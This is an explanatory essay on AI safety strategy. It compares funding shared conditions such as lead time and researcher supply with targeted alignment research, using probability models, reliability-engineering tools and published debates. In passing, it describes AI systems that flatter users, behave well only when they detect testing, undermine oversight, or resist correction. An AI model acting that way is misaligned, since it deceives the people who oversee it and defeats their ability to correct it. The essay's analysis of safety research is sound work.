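# Investing in common causes versus subproblem-specific AI alignment research

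## What common causes and subproblems are, and how the question arose

In AI safety, the choice between investing in common causes and doing subproblem-specific research is about how best to use additional money and researchers' time. A foundation with ten million dollars might fund subproblem-specific research by paying a laboratory to build a better test for deception in AI systems. If the test works, it will reduce one problem and leave the others roughly unchanged. The foundation might instead invest in common causes by training new researchers, or by supporting a campaign to give developers more time before the next dangerous system arrives, in the hope of helping with every problem at once. Arguments for this approach often start from the claim that humanity will tend to solve the separate problems together or fail at them together, because the same few conditions underlie all of them.

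Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) observe in *Misalignment or misuse?* that leading AI companies and academic safety researchers both treat it as a main route to safe AI. They argue that misaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning future AI agents with general intelligence) would pose catastrophic risks. An agent with the wrong goals has reason to resist correction, and the more capable it is, the better it can resist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that an aligned AGI would bring a substantial danger of its own, since people could use an obedient system to cause a catastrophe. Alignment is therefore only part of making AI safe, and it has many subproblems.

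### Five subproblems and what they share

A subproblem is one of the separate technical or institutional problems that must go well for advanced AI to be safe. Five will serve as examples throughout:

1. Specifying what people want, in a form that training can use. A system that learns to win approval may end up flattering its users and reinforcing their mistakes.
2. Making trained behaviour hold in new situations. Good conduct in short conversations is no guarantee of good conduct during a week of unsupervised work.
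3. Overseeing systems more capable than their overseers. People cannot reliably mark work that they cannot follow.
4. Detecting hidden misalignment. A system may behave well only because it can tell that someone is testing it.
5. Getting developers to adopt what works.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the field differently. It treats specification, design and verification as separate areas, and gives a further chapter to controlling systems after deployment, including a section on highly capable systems. On hidden misalignment, it reports that AI behaviour that undermines oversight is already a major obstacle to safety testing. On adoption, it says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough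 unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

How the subproblems fit together matters as much as how many there are. In an all-needed (or conjunctive) structure, developers must solve every subproblem, so their chance of overall success is limited by the bottleneck, the one they are least likely to solve. In a redundant structure, any one of several protections is enough. Engineers call this defence in depth, and Casper and Mindermann organise their agenda around it. The real structure seems to be a mixture of the two. Adoption looks necessary whatever else succeeds, because even a flawless method protects nobody if no developer uses it. Oversight and detection can partly substitute for each other, since a monitor that catches harmful actions does some good even when nobody has found the motive behind them.

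A common cause is a condition that raises or lowers the chance of success on several subproblems at once. The clearest example is lead time, the months or years that developers can spend on safety before someone builds more dangerous systems. Other examples are the supply of able researchers, scientific understanding of trained systems, competent institutions, and political will, meaning the readiness of governments and companies to make sacrifices for safety. Shared investment is spending meant to improve one of these conditions, while targeted research is technical work on a single subproblem. The choice between them should depend on marginal value, which is how much one extra unit of effort raises the chance of overall success.

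The distinction is sometimes unclear. For example, AI-assisted research, in which AI systems do most of the alignment research under human direction, could be either, depending on whether someone builds a general research tool or applies AI systems to one narrow question.

Developers already make this choice, though they may not describe it this way. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of work against misalignment. The first aims to understand why a system acts as it does, which helps people oversee it, and the second hardens the environments in which AI systems act. The company left out the science of deep learning and generalisation, which might well inform all five subproblems, because it was not confident that the field was mature enough to add value. It said it would be keen to include such work once there was sufficient evidence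 for it.

### An older argument about broad and narrow help

The question is older than the current alignment field. The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) asked whether to prepare for specific pivotal challenges or to strengthen humanity's capacity to meet whatever challenges come. He raised this in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, a talk to an audience from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

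The case for general capacity drew on historical examples. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, reports Beckstead's example of someone in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants future people to communicate quickly over long distances. Drafting telephone designs would have wasted that person's life, but teaching, or defending science against its political and religious enemies, might have helped a little. The essayist Brian Tomasik made a similar point about an altruist in 1800, who lacked most of modern economics, physics and biology. That altruist would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific cause, but might have guessed correctly that peace and good institutions would matter.

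Toby Ord, another philosopher, replied that these comparisons mislead because most of the existential risk humanity now faces comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century. Narrow work therefore has an identifiable target that it lacked in 1500. Ord added that broad efforts receive tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow ones, which should favour narrow work even among people who disagree about the merits of the two approaches.

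Ord's reply succeeds against proposals to address AI risk through general education or economic growth, but it is much less decisive within AI safety. Training alignment researchers is broad relative to the five subproblems but extremely narrow relative to world spending, so the funding gap Ord points to does little to help choose between training them and paying for a deception test. The historical examples are also weaker here, because their imagined altruists were guessing centuries ahead, whereas alignment researchers can experiment on early versions of the systems they worry about.

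The EA Forum entry also distinguishes between interventions that work through many causal paths and those that work through many causal steps, though people tend to call both "broad". Promoting peace does both. A common cause needs many paths, but the paths can be short. An extra year of lead time helps every research team almost directly, while reforming a university curriculum affects them after a decade, if at all.

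### Soares's list and the shared variable

The version of the argument that deals with correlation among AI problems owes much to a post of 27 July 2022 by Nate Soares (2022), *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organisation in California, at the time, put the chance of catastrophe from AGI within the lifetimes of people alive today above 90 percent. Readers kept taking this to mean that ruin required a narrow set of conditions. Soares replied that survival did, and listed what would have to go right.

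The list groups the conditions for success into three. The first group concerns the state of the world. Some workable plan for deploying AGI safely must exist, a leading organisation must know and accept it and have enough time to carry it out, and no government can wreck the attempt. The second group is technical. Researchers must see every lethal problem far enough ahead to solve it, and must do much of that work before they have an AGI to study. The third group concerns the organisations themselves. Managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great social and time pressure, and staff must avoid leaking the technology. Soares called this a toy model and said that some items could trade off against others. For example, a very good technical solution might make up for poor management.

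Multiplying the chances of a long list of conditions as though they were independent can make any outcome look hopeless. Three conditions with a 10 percent chance each, for example, would have a joint chance of one in a thousand. Soares granted that the listed problems are not independent, since ability to solve one is evidence of ability to solve the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances, and adding more problems cannot push it below the chance that Soares was simply wrong about humanity's future competence. If humanity turned out to be far more capable of handling AGI than it has seemed at handling other things, it would solve most of the listed problems together.

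The list includes both subproblems and common causes. Telling real alignment solutions from fake ones is a subproblem, while having enough time is a common cause that affects most of the subproblems. Treating the two as separate hurdles and multiplying the probabilities of clearing them counts the same shortage of time twice.

One reader concluded in the comments that if competence drives everything, people should work on raising it across policy, development, deployment and coordination. The reader thought this would be very hard but perhaps not impossible, since AI might improve human reasoning and planning as it advances. The reader guessed that Soares would object that any system able to help that much would be dangerous. Another reader doubted there would be time, because large institutions rarely change in under three years and the gap between AI that could help them and AI that could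 destroy them might be shorter.

Soares's own doubts were based on the pandemic. In the post, Soares described a world "pretty deep in the competence-hole", which a shock would more likely make stranger than more sensible. A companion piece from 2022, *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, explains the reasoning more fully. Soares had urged effective altruists to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI, particularly by seeking a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. By Soares's account, the campaigners achieved approximately nothing, even though the commercial interests behind that research were tiny compared with those behind AI and a pandemic had just killed millions of people.

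That is evidence, but from a single case, and replies to *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* objected that governments can be competent at one thing and hopeless at another that looks easier. Commenters offered the restriction of ozone-destroying chemicals, the destruction of most chemical weapons and the slow spread of nuclear weapons as possible successes, then argued about how many of these were easy because nobody powerful badly wanted the thing being restricted. One reply suggested that governments may have a general factor of sanity and still vary enormously in competence from task to task. If that variation matters more than the general factor, Soares's shared variable explains less than the argument requires. Subproblems would then be less correlated, and there would be less reason for despair, because an AI institute or a regulator could become competent without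 waiting for the rest of the government.

The same discussion produced a second model in 2022, usually known as the "three pillars": technical alignment, safety-conscious deployment decisions, and coordination among potential deployers. Success requires a total of 100 points across the pillars. A high score on one can make up for a low score on another, though each usually needs a minimum, so the model falls between an all-needed and a redundant structure. The pillars are correlated, since a more competent world with better-informed leaders would do better on all of them. Progress on one can also directly help another. For example, a reliable way to read an AI's intentions might earn 60 points as technical progress and also make good deployment decisions require almost no extra effort, because anyone could see whether a system was aligned.

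The model also includes conditions that affect every pillar but help some and hurt others, which complicates the case for shared investment. Having more companies at the frontier may speed up technical work, but it makes coordination harder. More time helps researchers, but it may also let more companies reach the frontier, so any agreement would have to include more parties.

### Correlation, cause, and a cause that money can move

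Soares and the reader who wanted to raise competence agreed that the subproblems correlate and agreed on why, but disagreed about whether anyone could make use of that fact. The debate involves three claims, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for the next.

Correlation is the degree to which success on one subproblem makes success on the others more likely. Two events A and B correlate positively when P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that when this happens, either one event causes the other or some earlier event causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and leading lady usually eat together, and on 10 percent of nights the food is tainted. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise,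 so each is ill on 17 percent of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9 percent of nights, but the actual figure is 7.3 percent. Yet for someone who already knows whether the food was tainted, learning that one actor is ill does not change the probability that the other is. Reichenbach called this "screening off": the common cause screens off one effect from the other.

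The troupe can remove the common cause by changing restaurants. If the food is clean every night, the chance that both actors are ill drops to 1 percent. In the encyclopedia's other stock example, a fall in atmospheric pressure is the common cause of a low barometer reading and a storm, which are therefore strongly correlated. But nobody can raise the pressure, so the barometer's only practical use is to help people prepare for the storm, for instance by taking an umbrella.

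One common cause linking the alignment subproblems is how hard alignment is by nature, which no one can change. Trained systems may readily absorb the intended goals, in which case specification, generalisation and detection would all be manageable, or they may not, in which case all three would be very hard. An observer who does not know which is true should expect the subproblems to succeed or fail together, and good news about one should raise hopes for the rest. A funder can only pay to learn more about how hard the problem is. Time, talent, understanding and institutions are common causes that people can change, at some cost and with varying reliability.

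Success on different subproblems can also be correlated without a common cause, because solving one directly helps solve another. For example, a tool for reading an AI's intentions may also improve deployment decisions. This kind of correlation is a reason to fund that tool, so it supports targeted research on a well-chosen subproblem.

Reichenbach's idea also doesn't carry over neatly to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account assumes some kind of objective probability, and a theatre troupe performs on many nights, whereas advanced AI is developed only once. The correlation among its subproblems therefore exists largely in someone's estimates, and it is stronger the less that person knows. For example, Soares's minimum estimate of the chance of survival is the chance that he had misjudged humanity. Investing in this common cause would mean making humanity more competent, not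 just learning that it is more competent than it looked.

### From problems after alignment to alignment itself

The most direct recent argument against tackling hard problems one research agenda at a time is Michael Dickens's essay *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, first published on 21 November 2025. It discusses the existential problems that would remain if alignment were solved, including misuse, the welfare of AI systems, conflict between powerful agents and moral error. Dickens assumes that transformative AI may arrive within a decade. He argues that researchers cannot tell how much progress they have made on these problems or how much remains, and that comparable questions in philosophy have seen little progress in 300 years. Getting even one of the problems wrong could be catastrophic, but most research addresses just one. Researchers might get lucky and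 solve one in time, but they are unlikely to solve them all.

Dickens concludes that people should work on making it more likely that all of these problems get solved, and considers four ways to do it: researching which topics would help with all of them at once, pausing frontier development, using human-level AI to help with the problems before anyone builds anything stronger, and steering a future superintelligence toward solving them. Dickens favours a pause but has doubts about whether one is achievable.

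The essay does not apply this argument to alignment. Its case for a pause rests partly on the claim that AI companies work actively on alignment but mostly ignore the other problems. The premises would also need new support. Alignment researchers have some ways to measure progress, since they can plant a flaw in a model and see whether a method finds it, but nobody can run that experiment on moral error. It is also not settled that every alignment subproblem must be solved, given how much oversight and detection can compensate for each other's failures. The concern about numbers carries over best. If several subproblems must all be solved within a few years and each project addresses one, then success requires either many successful projects or something that helps with all the subproblems.

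Dickens is also pessimistic about alignment. A later essay, *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (2026), argues that if humanity solves alignment on its present course, it will be by luck. Most of its complaints are about shared conditions: capabilities get more than 100 times as much investment as safety, companies drop safety commitments that become hard to keep, and pessimists are filtered out of positions of power. Dickens acknowledges in the comments that the essay spends minimal time justifying these claims. If they are right, these conditions are common causes of failure, and a better deception test would remove almost none of them.

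One reader of the LessWrong copy of *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* objected that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve the remaining problems itself, which would make alignment the only goal worth pursuing. Dickens answered that people use "alignment" to mean either an AI that works out ethics and acts on it or an AI that does what people want, and that almost nobody is working on the first. Whether alignment counts as a common cause depends on where one draws the boundary of the problem. People who work on alignment see a bundle of subproblems, while those worried about what comes afterwards see a common cause.

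Someone researching how AI could concentrate wealth and power replied differently. This reader also wanted a global pause but had no idea what one person could do to bring it about, and knew of some steps that might help with the narrower problem. A common cause can matter more than any single subproblem and still be the wrong thing for a particular person to work on for the next year.

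## How correlation changes the value of an extra unit of effort

In redundant structures, closer correlation between the subproblems strengthens the case for investing in what they share, because a shared cause may be the only thing likely to defeat every protection at once. In an all-needed structure the effect is less clear, because correlation can also raise the value of targeted research, sometimes by a larger factor. A small model with invented numbers helps to explain why and shows which assumptions the result depends on.

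### Five subproblems in a good or a bad world

Suppose developers must solve five subproblems and have a 60 percent chance of solving each. If the subproblems are independent, the chance of solving all five is 0.6⁵, or 7.8 percent.

Now give the subproblems a common cause. There is a 50 percent chance that the world is a good one, with plenty of lead time, able researchers and competent institutions. In the good world, developers have a 90 percent chance of solving each subproblem. In the bad world, they have a 30 percent chance. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in should still give each subproblem a 60 percent chance, the average of 90 and 30. But the chance of overall success is now much higher:

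0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 29.6%

Almost all of this comes from the good world, where developers solve all five subproblems 59 percent of the time, compared with about once in 400 attempts in the bad world. Correlation makes overall success nearly four times as likely without making any single subproblem easier on average, because the successes tend to fall in the same world. This effect is why Soares concedes that the chance of survival exceeds the product of the separate chances.

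The direction of the effect doesn't depend on the invented numbers. *STK3405*, a set of University of Oslo lecture slides by Huseby and Dahl, gives the general theorem. It applies to components that are "associated", which roughly means that good news about some of them is never bad news about the others. (Formally, any two yes-or-no measures that can only improve as the components improve must have zero or positive covariance.) If a system needs every component, this correlation makes its chance of success at least as high as it would be if the components were independent. If the system needs only one component, the correlation makes its chance of success no higher than under independence.

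That theorem is about the chance of success. A funder who wants to know how much an extra grant would change that chance needs a separate calculation.

### Two ways to spend the same money

Suppose a funder can afford one of two investments:

- A targeted project adds 10 percentage points to the chance of solving one subproblem. It does so in both worlds, from 90 to 100 percent in the good one and from 30 to 40 percent in the bad one.
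- A shared investment raises the chance of the good world from 50 to 60 percent. This adds 6 points to the chance of solving each subproblem.

The table compares how overall success changes when 10 points are added to one subproblem and when 6 points are added to all five. The column for independent subproblems uses the same additions but without the common cause.

| | Independent subproblems | Common cause |
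|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving all five | 7.8% | 29.6% |
| Gain from the targeted project | 1.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Gain from the shared investment | 4.7 points | 5.9 points |
| Shared gain divided by targeted gain | 3.7 | 1.8 |

The shared investment gains more in both cases because it adds 6 points to each of five subproblems, while the targeted project adds 10 points to one. Correlation multiplies the targeted gain by 2.6 but the shared gain by only 1.2, so the shared investment's advantage falls by about half.

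A better deception test matters only if developers also solve the other four subproblems, because failing at any one of them means failing overall. The chance of solving the other four is 0.6⁴, or 13 percent, if the subproblems are independent, and 33 percent with the common cause. Money spent on one subproblem is therefore less likely to be wasted when success on that subproblem tends to come with success on the others.

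The ratios in the table are also break-even cost ratios. The shared investment is worth buying at up to about 1.8 times the cost of the targeted project with the common cause, and up to 3.7 times if the subproblems are independent. Suppose it costs twice as much, so that the funder could instead pay for two targeted projects on different subproblems. If the subproblems are independent, the two projects would gain 2.8 points and the shared investment 4.7. With the common cause, they would gain 7.0 and 5.9 points, respectively. At that price, a funder who learns that the subproblems are correlated should switch from shared investment to targeted research.

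This result partly depends on how the shared investment works. A campaign for more lead time might change which world developers end up in, as the model assumes, but a general research tool might help somewhat in either world. If the tool added 6 points to each subproblem in both worlds, it would gain 11.4 points, 3.4 times as much as the targeted project. That ratio is close to the 3.7 for independent subproblems, so correlation would hardly affect the choice.

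### Why the two investments support each other

The targeted project raises the chance of overall success by 3.3 points on average, but the gain is 6.56 points in the good world and 0.08 in the bad world. Developers are three times as likely to solve each of the other four subproblems in the good world, so the project adds 3⁴, or 81, times as much there.

This makes the investments complements, meaning each is worth more when someone also makes the other. If a campaign has already raised the chance of the good world to 60 percent, the targeted project gains 4.0 points instead of 3.3. If the targeted project has already succeeded, raising the chance of the good world gains 6.5 points instead of 5.9, because the field can make better use of the extra time.

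The best choice also depends on how likely the good world already is. If its chance is only 10 percent, the targeted project gains 0.7 points, while the shared investment still gains 5.9 points for each 10-point increase in that chance, about eight times as much. The two are equally valuable only when the good world is about 90 percent likely. Someone who agrees with Soares that humanity has less than a 10 percent chance of survival would have to put the chance of the good world at roughly 17 percent or below in this model, where the shared investment gains at least five times as much as the targeted project.

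But the comparison assumes that a 10-point gain takes the same effort at every starting level. People often think the good world is unlikely because they expect governments and companies to resist the changes that would bring it about. If moving the odds from 10 to 20 percent takes ten times as much effort as moving them from 50 to 60, pessimism no longer favours the shared investment. Evidence that the good world is unlikely is often also evidence that its odds are hard to raise, and these two conclusions have opposite implications for a funder.

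The common cause might also be one that nobody can change, such as the inherent difficulty of alignment. The chance of overall success would still be 29.6 percent, and the targeted project would still gain 3.3 points, but the shared investment would gain nothing. A funder who is unsure whether money can change the common cause must multiply the shared investment's gain by the probability that it can. At equal cost, the shared investment beats the targeted project only if that probability is above about 56 percent.

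### When all the subproblems succeed or fail together

Even in the good world, developers might fail on one subproblem through bad luck and solve the rest. Perfect correlation removes this separate luck for each subproblem. It is as if humanity had a single competence score, drawn at random from 0 to 100, and each subproblem had a pass mark. A subproblem with a 70 percent chance of success has a pass mark of 30, and one with a 50 percent chance has a pass mark of 50. Any score that passes the hardest subproblem also passes the others, so the chance of solving them all equals the chance of solving the hardest one.

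Suppose the chances of solving the five subproblems are 50, 70, 70, 80 and 90 percent. Under perfect correlation, overall success is 50 percent likely. Raising the bottleneck from 50 to 60 percent adds 10 points to that figure. Raising the 90 percent subproblem to 100 adds nothing, and neither does targeted work on any other subproblem outside the bottleneck. Under independence, overall success would be 17.6 percent likely, and the choice of target would matter much less. Raising the bottleneck by 10 points would add 3.5 points to the chance of overall success, and raising the easiest subproblem by 10 would add 2.0.

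Perfect correlation can therefore make the right targeted project better than a shared investment. Adding 6 points to all five subproblems raises the smallest chance from 50 to 56 percent, while the project on the bottleneck raises it by 10 points. But it is hard to know which subproblem is the bottleneck. A funder who picked one of the five at random would gain 2 points on average. To do better than the shared investment at equal cost, the funder must be more than 60 percent sure of having picked the bottleneck.

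Targeting the weakest subproblem stops helping once it reaches 70 percent. Three subproblems are then tied, and improving only one of them doesn't raise the chance of overall success. The funder would have to improve all three together, which begins to resemble shared investment. Similarly, if all five subproblems start at 60 percent, overall success is 60 percent likely, and no project that targets a single subproblem can increase it.

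So the value of targeted research can rise with correlation and then fall. If each of the five subproblems has a 60 percent chance of success, adding ten points to one of them raises the chance that all five succeed by 1.3 points under independence, 3.3 points in the two-world model and zero under perfect correlation. Partial correlation helps because it makes the other four more likely to all succeed together, but there must still be some cases in which only the targeted subproblem would have failed.

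### When any one protection is enough

In a redundant structure, correlation strengthens the case for working on the shared cause of failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10 percent of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing.

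Most real cases lie between these extremes, and reliability engineers have a simple tool for them, the beta-factor model. It splits each protective layer's failures into independent ones, which affect only that layer, and shared ones, which disable every layer at once. *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, gives the example of two pressure sensors. Either sensor can break alone, but both will miss a dangerous rise in pressure if solids block their shared pipe connection or someone miscalibrates both.

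Let q be the chance that any one layer fails, b the fraction of its failures that are shared, and n the number of layers. The chance that every layer fails is approximately:

bq + ((1 − b)q)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, which extra layers can't reduce. The second is the chance that all the layers fail independently, and it shrinks rapidly as n grows. If three layers each fail 10 percent of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, the chance of total failure is 0.01 + 0.09³, or 1.07 percent. If the layers were fully independent, it would be 0.1 percent, so even a small shared fraction makes total failure more than ten times as likely.

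Funding a fourth layer would reduce the chance of total failure by 0.07 percentage points. Halving the shared fraction b would reduce it by 0.49 points, about seven times as much. Even a hundred layers would leave a 1 percent chance of failure, because they would all share the same weakness.

The size of b is an empirical question. According to Rausand, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, uses a checklist of about 40 questions to estimate it. The questions cover factors such as physical separation, diversity of technology and staff competence, and they give values between 1 and 10 percent for sensors. There is no such checklist for AI safety techniques, and several layers built on similar models could easily share more of their failures than two sensors do. If b were 50 percent in the example, the probability of total failure would be 5 percent, and a fourth layer would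 reduce it by only about 0.01 percentage points, while halving b would reduce it by 2.5.

The beta-factor model has known defects. It treats every shared failure as total, but a real shared cause often disables only some layers. Rausand gives the example of damp air in a room full of gas detectors, which makes all of them more likely to fail, but usually not at the same moment. That would leave time to notice and repair the first failure. The model also holds q fixed, so it wrongly counts shared failures that engineers remove as independent ones. Here the error is tiny, since keeping the independent part at 9 percent changes the benefit of halving b from 0.49 to 0.50 points. It would matter more if b were large.

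A funder can respond to correlated failures with carefully chosen targeted research, so this result is not in itself a reason to spend on time, talent or institutions. Rausand distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the similarity that exposes several components to that cause, such as a shared design, software, procedures or maintenance staff. An engineer can reduce shared failures by removing the root cause or by making the components less alike. For AI safety, making them less alike may mean funding research on an unusual technique. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prioritise techniques whose failures correlate less with those of other techniques, even if they fail more often.

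Broad conditions can also weaken several layers at once. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and ensuring that enough people survive to recover. It recommends splitting the budget between all three in most cases, and also reducing background risk factors such as bad global governance, which would not cause extinction by themselves but would weaken the defences.

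One reason to divide the budget among layers is that their failure probabilities multiply. *Defense in depth*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, explains that halving the chance that a threat gets past any one layer halves the total risk, whether that chance falls from 80 to 40 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. Funders should therefore look for the layer where a halving is cheapest, which may change as the cheap opportunities in one layer run out. But this rule holds only if improving a layer also reduces the failures it shares with the others. In the example with three layers, halving the independent failures of one layer reduces total risk only from 1.07 to 1.04 percent, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, which the improvement doesn't affect.

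### When some parts are necessary and others can substitute

To see how a mixture of the two structures affects the choice, suppose success requires both adoption by developers and at least one of two protections, oversight or detection. Each of the three has a 60 percent chance of succeeding, which is again the average of 90 percent in a good world and 30 percent in a bad one.

The chance of overall success is then 52.2 percent, compared with 50.4 percent if the three are independent. Correlation makes adoption more likely to coincide with a working protection, but it also makes the two protections more likely to fail together, and these effects nearly cancel. Looking only at the chance of success could therefore make correlation seem unimportant here.

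The choice of investment still matters. Raising adoption by 10 points increases overall success by 7.5 points, while raising detection by 10 points increases it by only 1.5, because oversight often succeeds when detection fails. The shared investment, which raises the chance of the good world by 10 points, increases overall success by 7.4 points. A project on adoption, which is necessary, is therefore about as good as the shared investment, while a project on one of the substitutes, such as detection, is only about a fifth as good.

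Unlike the targeted project in the all-needed model, detection helps more in the bad world than in the good one. It adds 2.1 points in the bad world and 0.9 in the good one, because a backup is more useful when the other protection is likely to fail. Funders who expect bad conditions therefore have some reason to pay for backups, even though those conditions make work on one of many necessary parts less worthwhile.

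### The eight conditions in Google's plan

Real plans can contain long all-needed structures. In June 2026, Michael Dickens applied this way of thinking to Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan, which Dickens considered the best from a frontier AI company. The essay, *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, identifies eight conditions for the plan to work:

1. AI capabilities improve fairly predictably, with no unexpectedly large jumps.
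2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is time to develop protections against them.
3. Someone can determine what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests can reveal dangerous capabilities if they exist.
5. The AI systems that help with alignment are themselves aligned, or their misalignment is easy enough to spot, or people can use them safely without aligning them.
6. Google devotes enough computing power to alignment when it could use that power for something more profitable.
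7. An AI system useful enough to solve alignment is not already an existential threat.
8. A strong AI system that falls short of superintelligence can solve alignment.

Dickens argues that the plan fails if any one of these conditions is false. If the conditions are independent and each is 90 percent likely, the plan has a 43 percent chance of working. If each is 80 percent likely, the chance is 17 percent. A reader could therefore find every condition reasonable and still have good reason to expect the plan to fail.

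The count of eight is open to dispute, however. Conditions 5 to 8 all concern using AI to do alignment research, which Dickens treats as a requirement of the plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is less definite, saying that AI may take on more safety work if progress accelerates sharply, but that the approach is not primarily aimed at building an AI system to do safety research. If developers could succeed without such a system, only the first four conditions would always be necessary. If those four were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all of them would be 66 percent.

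Correlation between the conditions also complicates the calculation. Accelerating progress would leave less time to develop protections and make developers rely more on AI for safety research. It would therefore make condition 2 less likely to hold and conditions 5 to 8 more important in the same scenario. Conditions 3 and 4 both depend on the quality of the science of testing. If each of the eight conditions is 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 20 to 90 percent, depending on how they are related. It would be 43 percent if they were independent, which seems unlikely.

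Dickens recognises this in a footnote, explaining that the joint probability of the conditions is what matters and that the number of conditions is only a rough guide to it. A plan with more conditions can be more likely to succeed. If each condition is 80 percent likely, a plan with three independent conditions has a 51 percent chance of success, while one with eight perfectly correlated conditions has an 80 percent chance.

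As a remedy, Dickens proposes "breadth-first" plans, which include several actions that rely on different conditions. If one action needs condition A, another needs B and a third needs C, the plan can still work if any two of those conditions fail. Google's plan already has some breadth, since its second line of work against misalignment is meant to limit the harm if training fails. Dickens wants more breadth within each part of the plan, but thinks breadth matters most at the top level, where the alternatives cover the most likely futures. The essay's model is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that considers four possible futures and what success would require in each.

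A breadth-first plan turns a structure in which every part is needed into a partly redundant one, so common causes of failure can undermine it. Suppose the three conditions A, B and C are each 60 percent likely. If they are independent, the plan fails only 6.4 percent of the time. If they depend on the good and bad worlds described earlier, it fails 17.2 percent of the time, because all three conditions are often false together in the bad world. The plan still fails far less often than any one of its actions alone, but having three actions doesn't make them independent. If all three need the same company to accept a delay, they will all fail if that company refuses.

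One commenter on Dickens's essay suggested adding low-effort measures that don't interfere with anything else, such as putting stories about well-behaved AI systems into training data. The commenter thought this was unlikely to have much effect alone, but that many such measures together might. If ten independent measures each have a 10 percent chance of working, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one works. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption about how models learn, that chance could be as low as 10 percent.

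### Costs, diminishing returns and harm

The comparisons above assume that each investment has a fixed effect and a fixed price. In practice, people can estimate the cost of a research project much better than the cost of making the good world more likely. A funder can get a budget for a deception test and judge from past work what it might achieve, but nobody has a reliable price for making competent institutions 10 points more likely. In the all-needed model, the shared investment matches a 10-point targeted project if it raises the probability of the good world by about 5.6 points. It is useful to ask someone proposing a campaign or a training programme whether it would achieve that increase, because a funder can compare a specific effect with the budget.

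Diminishing returns can change the results even more than costs can. In the all-needed model, the targeted project raises one subproblem from 90 to 100 percent in the good world, eliminating every remaining failure there, which few research projects do. Suppose it instead prevents a quarter of the failures in each world, raising the chance from 90 to 92.5 percent in the good world and from 30 to 47.5 percent in the bad one. The average increase is still 10 points, but most of it now comes in the bad world, where developers will probably fail on another subproblem. The gain in the chance of overall success falls from 3.3 points to 0.9.

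Under this assumption, the shared investment is 6.6 times as valuable as the targeted project, compared with 3.7 times if the subproblems are independent. Correlation now increases the shared investment's advantage, reversing the earlier result. The direction of the effect depends on whether targeted research still helps when conditions are already good. A project may keep much of its value in the good world if it makes a method work better for an able, well-funded team, but almost none if it does what such a team would have done anyway.

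Shared investments have diminishing returns too. The first extra year of lead time may let researchers run the most important experiments, while the fifth may let them run much less important ones. A funder with a large budget should therefore compare the next grant of each kind, and may end up paying for both even if one was clearly better at the start. The investments are also complements, which strengthens the case for a mixture, but only slightly in the two-world example, where making both investments gains 9.8 points and their separate gains add up to 9.2.

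Finally, some investments do harm. A campaign for more time might provoke a backlash that leaves governments less willing to regulate AI, or a training programme might supply talented people to teams that make AI more dangerous. Because a shared investment affects every subproblem, its mistakes can too. In the original model, a 22 percent chance that the shared investment lowers the odds of the good world by 10 points, instead of raising them, would cancel its advantage over a targeted project with no such risk. Targeted research is rarely that safe, since a faulty deception test could lead developers to release a system they would otherwise have held back. But researchers can try a test on models with known flaws before anyone relies on it, and there is no comparable trial for a political campaign.

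## Evidence on whether alignment subproblems succeed or fail together

Nobody can yet measure how closely the alignment subproblems are correlated, since developers have neither solved them nor conclusively failed. Researchers have instead looked for indirect evidence by comparing the weaknesses of different safety techniques, altering one behaviour in a model to see which others changed, and checking whether models that pass one safety test tend to pass others. The results are fairly good evidence that protections can fail together, but much weaker evidence that subproblems succeed together.

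### Seven techniques and the conditions that defeat them

Dung and Mai, who supplied the earlier example of ten unreliable protections, made the broadest comparison of techniques. Their paper circulated from October 2025, and a conference version followed in July 2026. It covers seven alignment techniques:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
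- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF):** an AI system does some or all of the rating, following principles that people have written.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will end up performing better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend.
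- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do. Developers train a stronger system on the results and repeat the process.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal activity that accompanies a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

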